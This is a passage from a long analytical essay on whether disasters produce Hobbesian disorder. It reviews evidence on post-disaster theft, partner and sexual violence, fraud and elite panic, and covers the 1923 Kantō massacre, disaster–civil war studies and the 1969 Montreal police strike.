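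Two hurricanes near Houston in 2005 provide a rough test. Michael Leitner and Marco Helbich found that burglary and car theft increased there around Hurricane Rita but did not change around Katrina. They suggest the difference arose because the authorities ordered an evacuation before Rita but not before Katrina. Thefts had already increased before Rita arrived, so the damage cannot have caused all the rise.

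Crime seems to have fallen in parts of Florida after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, even though the storm put the usual police out of action in some towns for weeks. There was mass looting around Homestead, yet people interviewed a month later told researchers that crime had dropped sharply because residents were guarding their own streets. Interviews cannot establish a crime rate, but this is one of the few cases in which police were absent for so long, and Hobbes would have expected things to get worse.

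*Examining Postdisaster Behavior Through a Criminological Lens* reports short-term increases in burglary after several recent, high-profile disasters. *Property Crime in Disaster* finds these increases where an area was already poor and both police and neighbours were absent afterwards. These conditions are plausible, but disasters may become high-profile partly because of looting, so a sample of high-profile disasters will probably overstate how often burglary rises.

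Crime can also fall after a disaster because the authorities close an area where it was common. In Christchurch, New Zealand, police recorded 20,423 assaults, burglaries, arsons and domestic violence offences in the two years to mid-2010, before a series of destructive earthquakes, and 16,664 in the two years from mid-2011, a fall of 18 per cent. Almost 12 per cent of the earlier offences took place in the central district, with its bars and shops. The authorities cordoned off the district, and crime there fell by almost 70 per cent. That accounts for nearly half of the citywide fall, which is therefore weaker evidence of solidarity than it first seems.

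### Violence in the home

Domestic violence often rises when other crime does not. A general drop in reporting cannot explain this pattern in Florida, because it would have lowered the domestic violence figures too. Recorded domestic violence also rose in Christchurch while the other three offences fell. *Natural disasters, violence and crime (2018)*, a master's thesis on Chile's 2017 wildfires, reports a substantial rise in domestic violence but no such rise in violent or property crime. It suggests that lost farming income was partly responsible.

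*Extreme events and gender-based violence* (van Daalen, Savić Kallesøe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies of storms, floods, droughts, heatwaves and wildfires. Most showed an increase in at least one form of violence against women, girls, or sexual and gender minorities, but most of the quantitative studies were of poor quality. A review by Thurston and colleagues (2021) also included earthquakes and tsunamis. According to The Mental Elf's *Review finds that violence against women and girls is exacerbated*, eight quantitative studies in Thurston's review found a link between disasters and violence against women and girls, three found a link only with violence by partners, and five found none. Several others had nothing to compare their figures with.

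The size of the increase is very uncertain. For Katrina, The Mental Elf reports a risk of partner violence five to eight times as high. Schumacher and colleagues surveyed 445 people in southern Mississippi and found that physical violence against women doubled, according to *Violence against children and natural disasters* (Cerna-Turoff, Fischer and colleagues, 2019). The survey took place in 2007 and covered the six months before and after the storm, so respondents had to remember when the violence had happened. Van Brown reports that requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz, California, rose by 50 per cent after the 1989 earthquake, but requests depend on whether women seek help as well as on how much violence they suffer.

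Evidence from several countries makes it likely that partner violence often increases after disasters. Many survivors lose their income, drink more, or live in crowded rooms. Some women become more dependent on a violent man, and losing a home can bring a woman back into contact with an abusive former partner. People in danger usually seek out those they know, which can put them at risk if those people are abusive.

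Partner violence is a serious harm, but it is not a war among strangers. Hobbes describes people of roughly equal power who fear each other because they cannot tell who will attack. A woman living with an abuser usually knows who is dangerous, and often cannot match his physical or financial power. Partner violence can also rise while the state is working normally. During heatwaves in Spain between 2008 and 2016, the risk of partner violence was 2 per cent higher and the risk of a woman being killed by her partner was 40 per cent higher, though the second figure was barely statistically significant.

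Sexual violence in camps and shelters is closer to what Hobbes feared, because the loss of protection contributes to it directly. Women may have to sleep among strangers, with no lock on the door and few police. The attackers in the studies that Thurston and colleagues reviewed included strangers and authority figures as well as partners and relatives. García Hombrados also cites a survey suggesting that the 2010 earthquake in Haiti led to sexual assaults in the following weeks. Even here, the violence is by some men against people who can do little to defend themselves, rather than a fight of everyone against everyone.

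The evidence on children is less clear. Cerna-Turoff and colleagues found 11 publications that compared violence against children with and without exposure to a disaster. They combined 67 estimates from eight of these and found that exposed children had 1.38 times the odds of experiencing violence (95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.90). This is weak evidence of an increase, especially since results varied widely between studies. Only four of the 11 publications specified a period after the disaster in which the violence occurred, so some of the others may have counted earlier violence. The reviewers could not confidently say that disasters increase violence against children, but they could not rule it out either, particularly because many studies sampled children at school and missed those who had dropped out.

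### Fraud

Fraud probably takes more money than looting after many disasters, and even researchers who doubt the stories of looting accept that fraud happens. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2006 that between $600 million and $1.4 billion of federal aid to individuals after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita was improper or potentially fraudulent. Some of that was error, because officials were rushing to pay people and did not always check names and addresses. Fraudsters also target survivors. Van Brown mentions such scams and lists both fraud and burglary among the crimes that followed Superstorm Sandy in 2012.

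Most of these crimes depend on working institutions. A false claim can succeed only if a government or insurer is paying out, and a dishonest builder needs customers who expect contracts to be honored. Fraud would be much less profitable in a war of all against all, so a large amount of it is a sign of opportunism, but also of a society that has kept much of its normal order.

### Crime by type and period

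The first few weeks after a disaster matter most for testing the Hobbesian model, but they are the hardest to measure. Annual crime figures combine them with the recovery period, and the figures rarely separate attacks by strangers from fights between people who know each other.

| Offence | First weeks | First year or so | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and other theft | Rises in some places, especially where homes are empty; no rise after Northridge | Lower in Florida and Chile; higher in dry, affluent parts of Brisbane and probably in Kenya | Home burglary lower for four years in Chile; property crime 8.5% higher over a decade after major US hurricanes |
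| Assault and other violence outside the home | No rise after Northridge; few other reliable figures | Lower in Florida; higher in Mexico and probably in Kenya | Very little evidence |
| Violence by partners | Probably rises in many places, but hard to measure | Often rises; size very uncertain | Recorded cases still higher in Christchurch |
| Sexual violence by others | Reported in Haiti and in camps; no reliable rates | Continues in some camps | Very little evidence |
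| Violence against children | No firm evidence of a rise | No firm evidence of a rise | Few studies separate the periods |
| Fraud | Starts with false aid claims | Can be very large | Continues with repairs and rebuilding |

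## What harm does the fear of disorder do?

Many people expect much more crime after a disaster than researchers find, and acting on that expectation can do harm even where there is little theft. This is consistent with Hobbes's argument, since mistaken distrust is enough to make people strike first in the sharing game. Officials can make the same mistake, and they control the police, the warnings and much of the relief.

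### From false belief to harm

Officials and managers sometimes hide a danger because they think the public will panic. Drury, Novelli and Stott mention in *Psychological disaster myths in the perception and management of mass emergencies* that event stewards and building managers use code words such as "Inspector Sands" instead of telling people there is a fire. That wastes time, and people are often slow to leave anyway. When Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime ran evacuation exercises in an underground station in Newcastle, passengers left much faster when they heard announcements explaining what was happening than when they heard only an alarm bell. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, urged residents to go about their lives, and later said he had wanted to avoid panic.

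Fear of looters can also take rescuers away from their work, as it did in New Orleans. After the 1964 Alaska earthquake, while residents were helping one another, the police in Anchorage suspended search and rescue and hastily deputised civilians to guard against a crime wave they thought was inevitable.

Aid may arrive late for the same reason. *Disaster Mythology and Availability Cascades* (Sun, 2013) describes how officials held back food, water and sanitation supplies from the New Orleans shelters until they had assembled large military escorts. Curfews and roadblocks meant to stop looters can slow relief workers and keep residents from returning home. Some residents refuse to evacuate so they can guard their property. Others arm themselves and treat strangers as looters, as happened in Algiers Point.

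Some of the harm comes after the disaster. Sun argues that legislators use the political attention that follows a disaster to pass unnecessary looting laws instead of measures against the next flood. She also reports that people from New Orleans faced discrimination when they looked for homes and jobs elsewhere, partly because of the stories about violence after Katrina.

### Elite panic

Elite panic means the fear of public disorder among officials or other powerful people, and the harmful measures it prompts. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess of Rutgers University coined the term. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, point out that people almost always accuse the general public of panicking, and describe three ways in which elites may be involved:

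- Elites fear that the public will panic. A mayor who plays down an epidemic for this reason is an example.
- Elites cause panic. The New Orleans police chief's stories about armed thugs may have frightened people who would otherwise have stayed calm.
- Elites panic themselves. Officials may be so afraid of disorder that they use force against people who are not a threat.

Clarke and Chess take some of their examples from their own research on the anthrax attacks of 2001, in which contaminated letters killed five people in the United States. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", which is fair because examples can show that elite panic happens but not how often.

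The American sociologist Kathleen Tierney argues in *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) that the idea of a fragile public regained currency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though people in the World Trade Center had behaved well. She thinks these beliefs persist because they are useful to organisations that want a larger role in managing crises at home, among them the intelligence and defence establishment, the information technology industry and security think tanks. If the public is likely to panic, there is a case for leaving crisis planning to experts and running the response through a chain of command.

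Such organisations plausibly benefited from the belief, but that doesn't show why they held it. Tierney also says they generally did not know the research on behaviour in disasters, so ignorance might be enough to explain the belief. Exaggerating disorder doesn't always benefit those who do it, either. Sun notes that local officials may exaggerate crime to get help sooner or to excuse a slow response, but that exaggeration has often delayed the help they wanted.

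### San Francisco, 1906

On 18 April 1906, within hours of the earthquake, Mayor Eugene Schmitz proclaimed that he had authorised soldiers and police to kill anyone they found looting or committing any other crime. He had no legal power to authorise this. The order made no exception for people taking food or for owners salvaging their own goods, and a soldier from outside the city could easily mistake those owners for thieves.

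Nobody knows how many people died as a result. Estimates range from a handful to several hundred, and the fires that burned for three days destroyed much of the evidence. In one confirmed case, members of a citizens' patrol shot and killed Heber Tilden, a relief volunteer, as he drove a car flying a Red Cross flag. Soldiers and well-off residents also looted Chinatown after its inhabitants had left.

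Schmitz issued the order to kill looters before he could have known how much looting there would be, and it did not stop the soldiers from stealing. Both facts count against the argument that the threat of death prevented general looting. Solnit argues that the troops also made the fires worse by driving out residents who could have saved their houses.

### Haiti, 2010

The earthquake of 12 January 2010 killed a huge number of people in and around Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. In *Edges of the State*, the American philosopher John Protevi argues that the US response should have put rescue first, relief second and security third. In his view, false fears of riots led the US to put security before relief, which delayed supplies to people who had already started rescuing one another. The retired general Russel Honoré, who had led troops in New Orleans, said the Haitians had been "their own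 first responders".

Contrary to Hobbes, Protevi concludes that people help one another by default and that states enforce policies that prevent this. He also describes how the fear of disorder can confirm itself. If officials delay aid for several days because they expect disorder, hungry people may start to take food, which then seems to justify the delay.

Protevi's chapter is an argued essay and does not measure how much of the delay was due to security. Aid was also delayed because the earthquake had wrecked the port and the airport had only one runway. Some concern about crime was reasonable, since more than 4,000 inmates had escaped from the main prison. But the aid agency Médecins Sans Frontières complained that the US-run airport had repeatedly turned away planes carrying its medical supplies, so the order in which flights landed mattered.

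### Who believes in disorder?

Drury and colleagues asked 448 people in the United Kingdom how much they agreed with statements about crowds in emergencies, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. The table gives the average scores on four topics.

| Group | People | Mass panic happens | Civil disorder happens | Survivors help one another | Coercion is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 115 | 4.07 | 4.17 | 4.79 | 3.95 |
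| Civilian safety professionals | 46 | 3.86 | 4.36 | 5.04 | 4.02 |
| Football stewards | 120 | 5.77 | 4.79 | 4.67 | 5.63 |
| General public | 89 | 5.30 | 4.95 | 4.91 | 4.89 |
| Students | 78 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 5.00 | 4.26 |

The police were neutral on both panic and disorder, while the public and the stewards believed in both. The stewards' beliefs are worrying because stewards help to evacuate stadiums, and they also supported coercion most strongly. Yet every group agreed that survivors help one another and rejected the idea that they wait helplessly for rescue. People seem to expect panic and disorder as well as mutual help.

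Belief in disorder was associated with support for coercion and accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in that support. Belief in panic accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in support for giving the public less information. However, some of the questions about what to do mentioned panic, which would have strengthened these links. On average, all five groups opposed restricting information, and the police opposed it most. The samples were not random, since the researchers found many of the officers at training sessions or through sympathetic colleagues. People's questionnaire answers may also differ from what they do when a radio call reports gunfire.

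American emergency managers have mixed views too. In a survey by the sociologist Henry Fischer that Sun cites, 85 per cent of local managers knew that survivors are usually the first to search for victims, but only half knew that victims generally do not panic. Thirty-nine per cent thought that residents would loot, which is hard to mark as right or wrong because a few residents do loot after some disasters. Managers with more education had more accurate views, but taking part in drills made no difference.

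### How the belief spreads

Sun attributes the persistence of these beliefs to an availability cascade, an idea she takes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, so the more often they hear about looting, the more likely it seems and the more they talk about it. Films supply examples even when no disaster has happened. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) traces a familiar plot back to *Panic in the Streets* (1950), in which officials try to stop a catastrophe in New Orleans while hiding it from the city's residents.

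The cascade occurs partly because people rely on one another for information. Someone who sees a neighbour's sign saying "Looters will be shot" may conclude that looters are around. With the phones down, people can't easily check, and believing a false report seems safer than ignoring a true one.

Some people go along with the belief that disasters cause disorder to protect their reputation. A governor may doubt that there will be looting but still send in the National Guard, because voters would not forgive a governor who did nothing. People then see the troops as proof that the danger is real.

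Sun adds a third process, which she calls a futility cascade. Before Hurricane Gilbert in 1988, one city's emergency manager knew that looting was rare but decided that the belief in it was too common to fight, so he took very public precautions to help residents feel able to evacuate. The disaster sociologist Thomas Drabek similarly recommends that officials loudly announce tight security and that citizens' patrols help the police. Sun objects that this confirms the public's fears and that the patrols could turn into vigilantes. Drabek's approach may well save lives during one storm and still make the next harder to manage, though neither effect is easy to measure.

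Contrary evidence does not necessarily weaken the belief that disasters cause disorder. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, many journalists were surprised by how little looting there was. They attributed this to Japanese culture, and some contrasted it with the discredited stories from New Orleans.

True reports can spread in these ways too, so a cascade is no evidence that a rumour is false. On St Croix in 1989, the stories of mass looting were true, although those of machete gangs were not. Sun's remedies include better-educated emergency managers, school lessons about how people behave in disasters, and tighter legal limits on using troops as police, which would do some good even if the belief never changed.

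### Hurricane Helene and the militia that wasn't there

Hurricane Helene struck Florida on 26 September 2024 and then caused floods and landslides that killed more than 100 people in North Carolina. The rumours that followed were mostly about the government. More than 2.5 million people read a post claiming that officials planned to seize the ruined town of Chimney Rock, according to PolitiFact's *Fact checking 5 misleading claims about Helene*. Rutherford County, where the town lies, denied the claim the next day. The county had little capacity to fight rumours. *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026) reports that its emergency operators received more than 500 missing-person requests within hours, and the county's public transit director was answering the phones and handling the press.

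Some people went without aid because of what they had heard. A US Forest Service official quoted in The Week's *Are climate conspiracy theories undermining disaster response?* said that people who needed help were refusing it, though there is no count of how many.

On Saturday, 12 October, the relief agencies acted on a false rumour. A Forest Service email told federal responders to leave Rutherford County because National Guard troops had met truckloads of armed militia "out hunting FEMA". In fact, a petrol station attendant had passed on a vague threat by one customer, and soldiers had called the sheriff. Deputies arrested a 44-year-old man with a rifle and a handgun, and concluded that he had acted alone. ABC News' *Man accused of making threat says he believed social media reports* gives his explanation that he had read that FEMA was refusing to help, went to see for himself, found "absolutely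 nothing there", and stayed to volunteer all day.

FEMA paused some of its work and stopped going door to door. CBS News' *Arrest made after FEMA crews forced to relocate amid reported threats* says the agency moved its teams to fixed sites in a county where nearly 65,000 people were still clearing mud and debris. Workers were back in the field on Monday. The alarm also reached Yancey County, about 70 miles away, where a state medical team abandoned a field clinic during the night. Raw Story reports the order came from a programme director in Raleigh, more than 250 miles away.

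Reason's *The Panic Over an Imaginary Militia 'Hunting FEMA' Did More Damage* argues that the scare was worse than the threat. That is probably true of Rutherford County, but the responders had some grounds for fear. In Tennessee, a sheriff told the Associated Press that an armed group had harassed aid workers, though nobody drew a gun (ABC News' *Witnesses saw an armed group harassing Helene aid workers*). Carrier Management (2025), citing internal records, reports that FEMA staff received death threats and that a prank call brought a large police response to a house owned by the agency's head. It was reasonable to pull teams out for a night on a report of armed men, but it was a mistake to pass on the report as fact before anyone had checked with the local sheriff.

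Bittle (2026), in *Extreme weather is creating a perfect storm of misinformation*, thinks the problem is worse than ever. He blames social media companies that have given up moderating posts, staff cuts at government agencies, and generative AI, a new and poorly understood source of information. He may be right that misinformation now spreads faster and further, but most of the people questioned after the Arkansas tornado of 1952 had also heard stories of looting. North Carolina officials told Long that they are now better prepared.

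### When is it reasonable to plan for disorder?

Officials could reply that mass looting does happen and that they would be negligent to ignore it. The Virgin Islands provide some support for this argument, since the early curfew and troops in 2017 may have prevented looting like that of 1989 and 1995. A precaution can be worthwhile even when the danger is rare, as fire insurance is.

Whether a precaution against violence is worth taking depends on what it displaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people in a shelter without water will die if a convoy waits a day for an armed escort, and that an attack on an unescorted convoy would cause five deaths. If the escort would prevent any attack, waiting saves lives only when the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. Officials who believe the rumours might put the chance at 50 per cent and wait. If it is actually 1 per cent, two people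 die to avoid an expected 0.05 deaths. But if an escort is ready at once, officials should send it even when the chance is 1 per cent. Posting spare guardsmen outside shops is therefore easy to defend, but taking police off rescue work needs strong evidence of violence.

The term "elite panic" also uses "panic" more loosely than researchers did when they defended the public. They defined it narrowly, as flight in which people disregard others. By that standard, a governor who sends troops to please voters is not panicking, and neither is a police chief who repeats a false report. If any fearful overreaction by an official counts as panic, then many frightened evacuees panicked too. In an interview quoted in Schneier's *Elite Panic*, Solnit also says that elites tend to believe human nature is "essentially monstrous". But the British police officers in the survey disagreed that people in crowds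 act selfishly, while the general public agreed.

Ordinary people can be at least as afraid of disorder as officials are, and the men with guns in Algiers Point were residents. But officials' mistakes affect a whole city. Schmitz's fears would have mattered much less if he had not been able to send armed men into the streets with permission to kill.

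## Do disasters lead to massacres, uprisings or civil war?

Survivors can help their neighbours and attack outsiders at the same time. After the cyclone in Vanuatu, people favoured their own group when they divided money, but went no further. After the Japanese earthquake of 1923, neighbours organised patrols to protect one another and used them to hunt down Koreans.

### The Kantō massacre

A magnitude 7.9 earthquake struck Tokyo, Yokohama and the surrounding Kantō region just before noon on 1 September 1923. The earthquake and the fires it started killed roughly 100,000 people. By that evening, rumours were spreading that Koreans were setting fires and preparing to attack. Japan had annexed Korea in 1910 and crushed an independence movement there in 1919, and Japanese newspapers had often printed sensational stories about Korean plots. Hasegawa (2022), in *The 8 p.m. Battle Cry*, describes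 men pushing through the crowd outside the Imperial Palace that night, shouting at people to put out their lights because Koreans were coming. People had already begun killing Koreans in Yokohama and other parts of Tokyo.

The authorities spread the rumours much further the next day. Ishiguro reports in *The Theory of a Government Plot?* that the Tokyo police put up posters about poisoned wells and the army handed out leaflets warning of Korean troublemakers. On instructions from the Home Ministry, officials in Saitama, north of Tokyo, urged local authorities to work with army reservists, fire brigades and youth associations. On 3 September the ministry sent every prefectural governor a telegram saying that Koreans were carrying bombs and starting fires in the capital.

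About 3,700 vigilante groups formed in the region within a week. They stopped passers-by, listened for Korean accents and killed many of those who failed the test. They also killed at least 58 Japanese people, nearly all of whom they had mistaken for Koreans.

Soldiers and police officers took part too, according to official records collected in *殺傷事件の発生* ("The Outbreak of Killings"), a chapter of a report for Japan's Cabinet Office. On 3 September, three soldiers and five policemen were escorting about 30 Koreans through Tokyo when the prisoners tried to escape. Seventeen jumped into the river, and the soldiers shot them at the request of the police. Police officers and refugees beat others to death.

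That afternoon, about 200 people died at Ōshima, on the eastern edge of the city. The army said that a crowd and police officers killed them while soldiers tried to stop it. But a Tokyo police official told the Foreign Ministry that 300 to 400 people had been shot or beaten to death there. The army recorded the victims as Koreans, although government leaders privately understood that they were Chinese labourers. In November, senior ministers decided to conceal the incident.

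On 3 September the government banned vigilantes from carrying weapons and began to deny the reports it had helped to spread, but crowds kept killing people for several more days. More than half of the 233 Koreans whose killings led to prosecutions were in custody or on their way to it when crowds killed them. This share is probably higher than in the massacre as a whole, because prosecutors concentrated on attackers who had defied the police. The courts were lenient. Of the 125 defendants for whom Ishiguro cites figures, only 32 served their sentences, and the longest sentence was four years.

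### Did officials invent the rumours?

Historians disagree about whether officials invented the rumours or picked them up from the public. Both camps agree, according to Hasegawa, that the state did much of the spreading. Hasegawa argues that officials staged the scare to turn people against Koreans instead of the government. Food shortages had led to large riots in 1918, and Tokyo's police chief, Atsushi Akaike, feared more of them. On the afternoon of 2 September the police decided to conduct what they called a "grand propaganda operation". Akaike later praised its results and wrote that the riots they had feared most had been almost completely "nipped in the bud".

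Some officials believed the rumours. A naval officer at a radio station east of Tokyo called for help against Korean troops who did not exist. Akaike and the home minister, Rentarō Mizuno, also had personal reasons to fear Korean radicals. Both had gone to govern Korea in 1919, and a Korean threw a bomb at the governor-general on the day they arrived. Ishiguro considers a government plot highly possible but concedes there is no decisive evidence that officials made up the rumours. Elite panic and deliberate manipulation may both have played a part, possibly in the same person.

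### How many people died?

The estimates differ so much because the government did not try to count all the victims and did not help the Koreans who tried. The table draws on Ishiguro, the Cabinet Office chapter and another part of the same report, *殺傷事件の検証* ("Examining the Killings").

| Who made the estimate | Koreans killed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Ministry, November 1923 | 233 | Covers only killings that led to prosecution |
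| Tokyo office of Korea's colonial government | About 813 | Based on private enquiries by officials |
| Korean relief group, by October 1923 | About 2,600 to 3,460 | Conflicting figures for some places |
| Korean relief group, November 1923 | 6,661 | Gives no location more exact than a prefecture for 4,051 deaths |
| Fuse Tatsuji, a civil liberties lawyer | 6,000 to 7,000 untraced | May include people who died in the earthquake or left |

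Without the 4,051 deaths that lack an exact location, the relief group's final figure would be 2,610, almost the same as one version of its earlier count. Some of those 4,051 deaths were probably real, since Yokohama had hardly any working police to record killings. The Cabinet Office chapter puts killings of people of all nationalities at between one and several per cent of the earthquake's deaths, or roughly 1,000 to several thousand people. A toll in the thousands is much more likely than one in the hundreds, but the evidence does not support an exact figure.

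The number of Chinese victims is better established. The researcher Fumiko Niki compared four lists of names, added the results of fieldwork in China in 1990, and arrived at 656 dead and 11 missing.

### Do disasters start civil wars?

One massacre cannot show how often disasters lead to organised violence. Countries with many war deaths also tend to have many disaster deaths. Of the 30 countries with the most battle deaths between 1989 and 2018, 20 had also lost more than 1,000 people to disasters, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (2019). This overlap doesn't prove that disasters cause war, because poverty and bad government could cause both, and war leaves people less able to survive a flood.

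Two early studies tried to isolate the effect of disasters on conflict, and both found that disasters increase it. Brancati (2007) examined 185 countries from 1975 to 2002 and found that earthquakes made conflict within a country more likely, especially when strong ones struck crowded areas of poorer countries. Brancati suggested that competition for scarce necessities was the reason. Nel and Righarts (2008), in *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict*, studied many kinds of disaster in 187 states and other political units from 1950 to 2000. They found a higher risk of violent civil conflict, mainly in low- and middle-income countries with high inequality, slow growth and governments that were neither fully democratic nor fully autocratic.

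*Disasters may lead to civil war* (Disaster Prevention and Management, 2009) puts the effect of one disaster at 30 per cent. Civil wars seldom begin in any given year, so the risk would still be low after a 30 per cent increase. If a country had a 2 per cent chance of a new conflict, for example, its chance would rise to 2.6 per cent.

Later studies of storms, floods and other climate-related disasters found no such increase. *Don't Blame the Weather!* (Slettebak, 2012) used worldwide data from 1950 onwards and found that countries struck by these disasters had a lower risk of civil war. Science Norway reports that the study matched nearly 8,000 disasters with conflicts that began in the same year or the next. *Climate-Related Natural Disasters, Economic Growth, and Armed Civil Conflict* (Bergholt and Lujala, 2012) found that disasters considerably reduced economic growth but did not make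 conflict more likely, either directly or by slowing growth.

Slettebak's project tested the theory that scarcity leads to fighting against disaster sociologists' view that shared danger unites people. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), most of the evidence favoured the sociologists. But a lower risk of war does not prove that people felt more united, because floods can also keep armies off the roads and leave rebels without food or money.

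### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from studying different hazards. Brancati studied earthquakes, Slettebak studied storms, floods and droughts, and Nel and Righarts combined geological and climatic disasters. Earthquakes could increase the risk of war even if storms do not.

The studies also used different measures. Brancati counted countries where a civil war was under way, whether new or old, while Nel and Righarts looked at new conflicts. Suppose that 20 countries are at war and that four wars normally begin and four end each year. If disasters prevent two of those wars from ending, 22 countries will be at war the following year, although no more wars than usual have begun.

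Ahlerup (2009), in *Earthquakes and Civil War*, studied earthquakes from 1947 to 2001 and found that moderate ones made new civil wars more likely. Strong ones made new wars less likely and existing wars more likely to end. Ahlerup's explanation is that people who have lost their livelihoods have less to lose by joining a rebel army, but a very destructive earthquake may leave rebels with too little to seize or to pay their fighters with. Brancati had used the same raw earthquake data and found that stronger earthquakes had a larger effect on conflict. Very strong earthquakes in populated areas are rare, so a few cases or a different measure of severity could change the result.

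The results also depend on what a study controls for. Large, poor countries have more disasters and more civil wars, so a study that does not control for population and poverty will exaggerate the effect of disasters. Bergholt and Lujala compared each country with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between countries, such as location. But if disasters lead to war by making people poorer, a study that holds income constant will miss that effect. Bergholt and Lujala checked for this by testing separately whether growth lost to disasters led to conflict.

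Whether an event is recorded as a disaster can depend on politics. The most widely used international database includes an event if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or an appeal for foreign aid. A government that is already losing control may protect people from a storm less well than a stronger government would. Unrest can therefore help turn a storm into a recorded disaster, and the disaster may then appear to have caused the unrest.

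Newer research has concentrated on where disasters raise the risk of armed conflict. *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* (Ide, Brzoska and colleagues, 2020) combined statistics with case studies and found that the risk rose only in countries with large populations, low development and ethnic groups excluded from power. The main reason seems to be that disasters give armed groups an opportunity, for example when the government's forces are busy elsewhere. This finding could reconcile the earlier results, since an effect limited to some countries can disappear in a worldwide average.

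National figures may also miss fighting that moves from one district to another. In *Conflicts in Spatial Networks*, Amarasinghe, Raschky and colleagues model how a disaster in one district can lead to more battles in connected districts. They test the model with monthly data from 5,944 African districts, whereas most earlier studies used yearly national figures.

The evidence moderately supports the claim that disasters can raise the risk of civil war in poor, divided countries where some groups are already prepared to fight. It does not support the claim that disasters usually cause civil wars.

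### Aceh and Sri Lanka

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 struck two places with long separatist conflicts. One was Aceh, in Indonesia, where rebels had fought for independence since 1976. The tsunami killed about 168,000 people in Indonesia, most of them in Aceh. In August 2005 the rebels and the government signed a peace agreement, and the rebels disarmed and gave up their demand for independence in return for self-government.

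In Sri Lanka the tsunami killed more than 30,000 people. The government and the Tamil Tigers, who wanted a separate state in the north and east, had agreed to a ceasefire in 2002. Violence fell at first after the tsunami, but the two sides then quarrelled over control of foreign aid. In June 2005 they agreed to share it, but Sinhalese nationalists opposed the deal and the Supreme Court suspended important parts of it. Full-scale war resumed in 2006 and lasted until the army defeated the Tigers in 2009.

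Ahlerup suggests that the outcomes may have differed because the destruction was far greater in Aceh. But the conflicts were also at different stages. Before the tsunami, the Indonesian army had weakened Aceh's rebels, and contacts about new peace talks had begun. The Tigers still had a strong army and governed territory, so letting them distribute aid would have meant treating them as a government. The tsunami seems to have sped up a settlement that both sides in Aceh had reasons to want, while in Sri Lanka it seems to have added aid to the issues the two sides were fighting over.

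### Group violence and Hobbes

Organised violence requires the attackers to cooperate. The Kantō vigilantes shared out patrols, trusted their neighbours with weapons and acted on one another's warnings. Civil war takes even more cooperation, because rebels have to recruit, feed and pay an army. In a war of all against all, nobody could organise patrols or an army. The bonds that lead survivors to rescue one another can also make them more dangerous to people they regard as outsiders.

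Hobbes allowed for confederacies, and his idea of "anticipation" applies to groups as well as individuals. Many vigilantes attacked because they thought Koreans were about to attack them. But Hobbes assumes that the two sides are roughly equal in power, and here large armed groups usually attacked small numbers of unarmed people.

The killing also did not depend on the state being absent. Crowds in Saitama and Gunma, away from the worst destruction, stormed police stations that were still open, and elsewhere the police joined in the killing. The government's change of course seems to have helped end the massacre, which fits Hobbes's view that authority restrains violence, but the government had earlier encouraged the killing.

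Yokohama came closer to the condition Hobbes described. On 2 September looters, some of them armed, began emptying the customs warehouses. Many customs officers fled, and the police had nobody to send. Most of the goods were gone by the time the army took control on 5 or 6 September. People also stole or borrowed more than 500 rifles from the city's schools. Children later played at looting in Yokohama and at persecuting Koreans in Tokyo.

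This kind of massacre can also happen without an earthquake. *Migrant Labor and Massacres* compares the killings of 1923 with the massacre of Chinese people in colonial Korea in 1931. In both cases, most of the attackers and victims were lower-class male workers, and the violence came during an economic depression. The Kantō earthquake gave people who were already hostile an occasion to attack, and it made false reports harder to check.

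### Which fears are reasonable?

Minorities have good reason to fear rumours after a disaster, especially if officials repeat them. A warning that names an ethnic group is much more dangerous than one that describes a particular suspect, because frightened people may attack anyone in the group. Taking the threatened group into custody protects them only if the guards are willing and able to defend them.

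*Lessons from the Great Kantō Earthquake* (2023) describes two studies that the Japanese military and police prepared in the early 1960s. Both predicted that another great earthquake in Tokyo would lead to false rumours and vigilante violence, as in 1923. Yet the military's study also considered detaining Koreans and other foreigners, the people whom the vigilantes had attacked. The South China Morning Post reports that a government panel on a future Tokyo earthquake has cited 1923 in a warning about unrest and failed communications.

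Fast, visible relief may prevent some of the disorder. According to the Cabinet Office chapter, most of the looting in 1923 took place in Yokohama and other towns where official relief had hardly begun. In countries with an armed conflict, who hands out the relief also matters, and rivals can probably agree on that more easily before a disaster than once aid is arriving.

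## Would the findings hold if order failed for months across a whole country?

Nearly all the disasters sociologists have studied were short and local, and happened inside a working state. The police may be unable to reach a flooded town for a few days, but its residents know that soldiers and supplies are on the way and that the courts will reopen. People who share their food can expect to buy more, and anyone who robs a neighbour may be punished later. Such disasters leave in place the "common power" that Hobbes thought peace required. The most serious objection to the reassuring findings is therefore that the people studied still expected the state's help.

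Quarantelli's distinction between disasters and catastrophes only partly answers this objection. He drew it in *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (2000), five years before Katrina, and his later essay for the SSRC gives some extreme cases. The 2004 tsunami killed nearly all the medical staff in some Indonesian towns, and Hurricane Andrew wrecked police and fire stations in southern Florida. But in his account, outsiders then take over many of the leading roles and the national government becomes directly involved. If a whole country broke down, the only outsiders would be foreign ones. His reassuring claim about how individuals behave in catastrophes also covers only the time around impact.

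Few events have combined a long, nationwide loss of policing with severe scarcity and no hope of rescue, and researchers could seldom work during them. Most of the relevant evidence comes from events with only some of these conditions.

### When the police stop work

A police strike removes the officers but leaves homes standing and shops stocked. Police and firefighters in Montreal walked out over pay on 7 October 1969, and the first bank robbery came within three and a half hours. According to Time magazine's report that month, robbers held up six banks, looters hit more than 100 shops, and gunfire killed a provincial police officer and a male burglar. A doctor shot the burglar in the doctor's suburban home. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* reports that the disorder lasted about 16 hours and injured about 30 people.

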